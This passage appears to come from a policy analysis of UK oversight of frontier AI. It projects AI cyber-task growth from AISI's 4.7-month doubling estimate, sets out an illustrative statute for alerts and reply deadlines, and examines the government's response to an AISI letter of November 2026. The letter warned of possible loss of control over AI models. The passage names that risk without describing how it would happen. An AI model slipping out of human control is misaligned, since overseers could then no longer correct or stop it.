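If the length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4.7) over t months, or about 5.9 over a year. If the Climate Change Committee published a report on 30 June, the government would normally reply on 15 October, 107 days or about 3.5 months later. In that time, the length would grow by a factor of about 1.7.

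AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. At the faster rate, that figure would rise to 27 minutes by the time ministers replied in October, and to 94 minutes after a year.

| Time allowed for the government's answer | Growth if task length doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (EU decision on a complete alert) | 1.04 times | 1.07 times |
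| 45 days (first answer to the US nuclear safety board) | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 90 days (answer to US accident investigators) | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 107 days (answer to a report by the Climate Change Committee) | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| One year (Treasury's answer to the OBR on fiscal risks) | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |

These figures describe one narrow ability, and the danger does not necessarily grow by the same amount, since a model that can complete longer exercises may still fail against a well-defended bank. AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. Still, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. METR, a research group that measures software tasks, published data that imply 4.2 months.

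Two models that AISI tested after February, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, far exceeded the 4.7-month trend. AISI could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. A reply may therefore go out of date sooner than the table indicates.

A yearly report with an October reply would be too slow for a warning about a particular model, but it would work better for broad trends and gaps in the law. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined two years of tests, and the broad direction it described was still useful after the next model appeared. A finding that the institute has no legal right to see models stays true until Parliament changes the law.

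Shorter deadlines also have a drawback. The British government often answers the Climate Change Committee with "in due course" even when it has more than three months to reply, so with two weeks it might give no other answer. An emergency answer would have to address a few specific questions and leave the wider policy for later.

### An illustrative statute

The draft below is an illustration of how Parliament might combine the tools used elsewhere. None of the organisations discussed here has proposed it.

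| Provision | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Regular report | The assessor reports to Parliament every March and September, with no more than ten recommendations. Each report repeats some earlier tests and grades what ministers did after their last reply. |
| Urgent alert | The assessor can send the Prime Minister an alert at any time if it has reason to suspect a severe risk. It publishes the alert within seven days. |
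| Reply deadline | Ministers have 14 days to answer an alert and 45 days to answer a regular report, counted from the day they receive it. Only the assessor can agree to an extension, and only once. |
| Classified annex | Dangerous details go to ministers and the Intelligence and Security Committee. The public version discloses that an annex exists. The same deadlines apply. |
| Access power | A company that offers a frontier model in Britain must provide the model, its test results and its incident records on request, including before release. The assessor publishes any refusal, and a court can order compliance. |
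| Reasons for refusal | Ministers accept or refuse each recommendation, in whole or in part. Acceptance needs a date for action, and refusal needs reasons. |

The assessor would decide for itself when to send an alert, as the OBR can now report on a major measure without a request. The EU's scientific panel can also start its own alerts, but needs the votes of 31 part-time members. A small full-time board could act within a day.

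The limit of ten recommendations would help both officials and the assessor. Officials could answer ten in 45 days, unlike the 300 climate recommendations of 2023, and the assessor would have to choose the most important ones. However, the assessor might combine several demands in each recommendation, which is hard for any statute to prevent.

Counting the response period from receipt gives secret recommendations a clear deadline, which they lack under the American nuclear law. Ministers could no longer extend the deadline every year, as they did with the climate replies. Requiring a date is meant to stop them from answering "in due course". An undecided minister could accurately reply that the recommendation is refused for now, and explain why.

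The statute should also let deputies send alerts when the board has vacancies, so that the assessor does not stall as the American nuclear board has. It should set a budget for several years and give a parliamentary committee a veto over appointments and dismissals. The access power should cover only the most capable models, or AISI would spend its time processing paperwork from small companies.

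Even then, a minister could promise action by June and miss the deadline. The assessor would report the failure in September, and MPs could question the minister, but a court would be unlikely to order a particular AI policy.

### The November letter under these rules

AISI's directors could have sent their letter of 29 November 2026 as an alert, even though they were uncertain, because the draft requires only a reason to suspect a severe risk. A rule that required proof, or even a probability above one half, might have excluded the letter.

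The draft would have required the letter to be published by 6 December. Burnham's office published it on 30 November, so the draft would not have made it public any sooner, but he could not have kept it private.

Burnham's reply would have been due by 13 December. He had already made an announcement on 30 November, so the draft would have changed the content of his answer more than its speed. The Straits Times reported AISI's judgement that current safety methods have "significant limitations". Burnham answered with a general principle of independent checks. If AISI had recommended compulsory checks, he would have had to either accept the recommendation and give a date or explain why he refused it.

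Several of the government's more specific promises that day concerned cyberattacks rather than the loss of control that the letter warned about. The previous week, attackers had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI. Burnham ordered an investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, and the Prime Minister's Office promised a national cyber plan on 9 December. These were sensible responses to attacks already under way. Burnham's main plan for loss of control was an international agreement in 2027. If leaders took a year to reach one and AISI's 4.7-month doubling trend continued, models would by then complete cyber tasks nearly six times as long.

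The draft's access power would have mattered in September, when American officials reportedly made British testers wait for new models. It would have required AISI to disclose any refusal, so MPs would not have had to learn of the problem from the press, but it could not have overruled the US government.

The draft would have made more difference to a less welcome warning. Under the two-month convention, the government should have replied to the human rights committee's report on AI by 14 November 2026, but it had not published a reply by 17 November. The same Prime Minister answered AISI's letter in a day. The reports were different, and a parliamentary committee is not an expert assessor, but the contrast suggests that ministers' interest in a warning affects how quickly they respond.

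The formal procedure could also have delayed or prevented warnings. If every alert triggered a 14-day deadline and a public argument, AISI's directors might have waited for stronger evidence or asked lawyers to review the wording. Civil servants might have discouraged them from sending an alert at all. The draft would have to leave the directors free to warn ministers informally as well.
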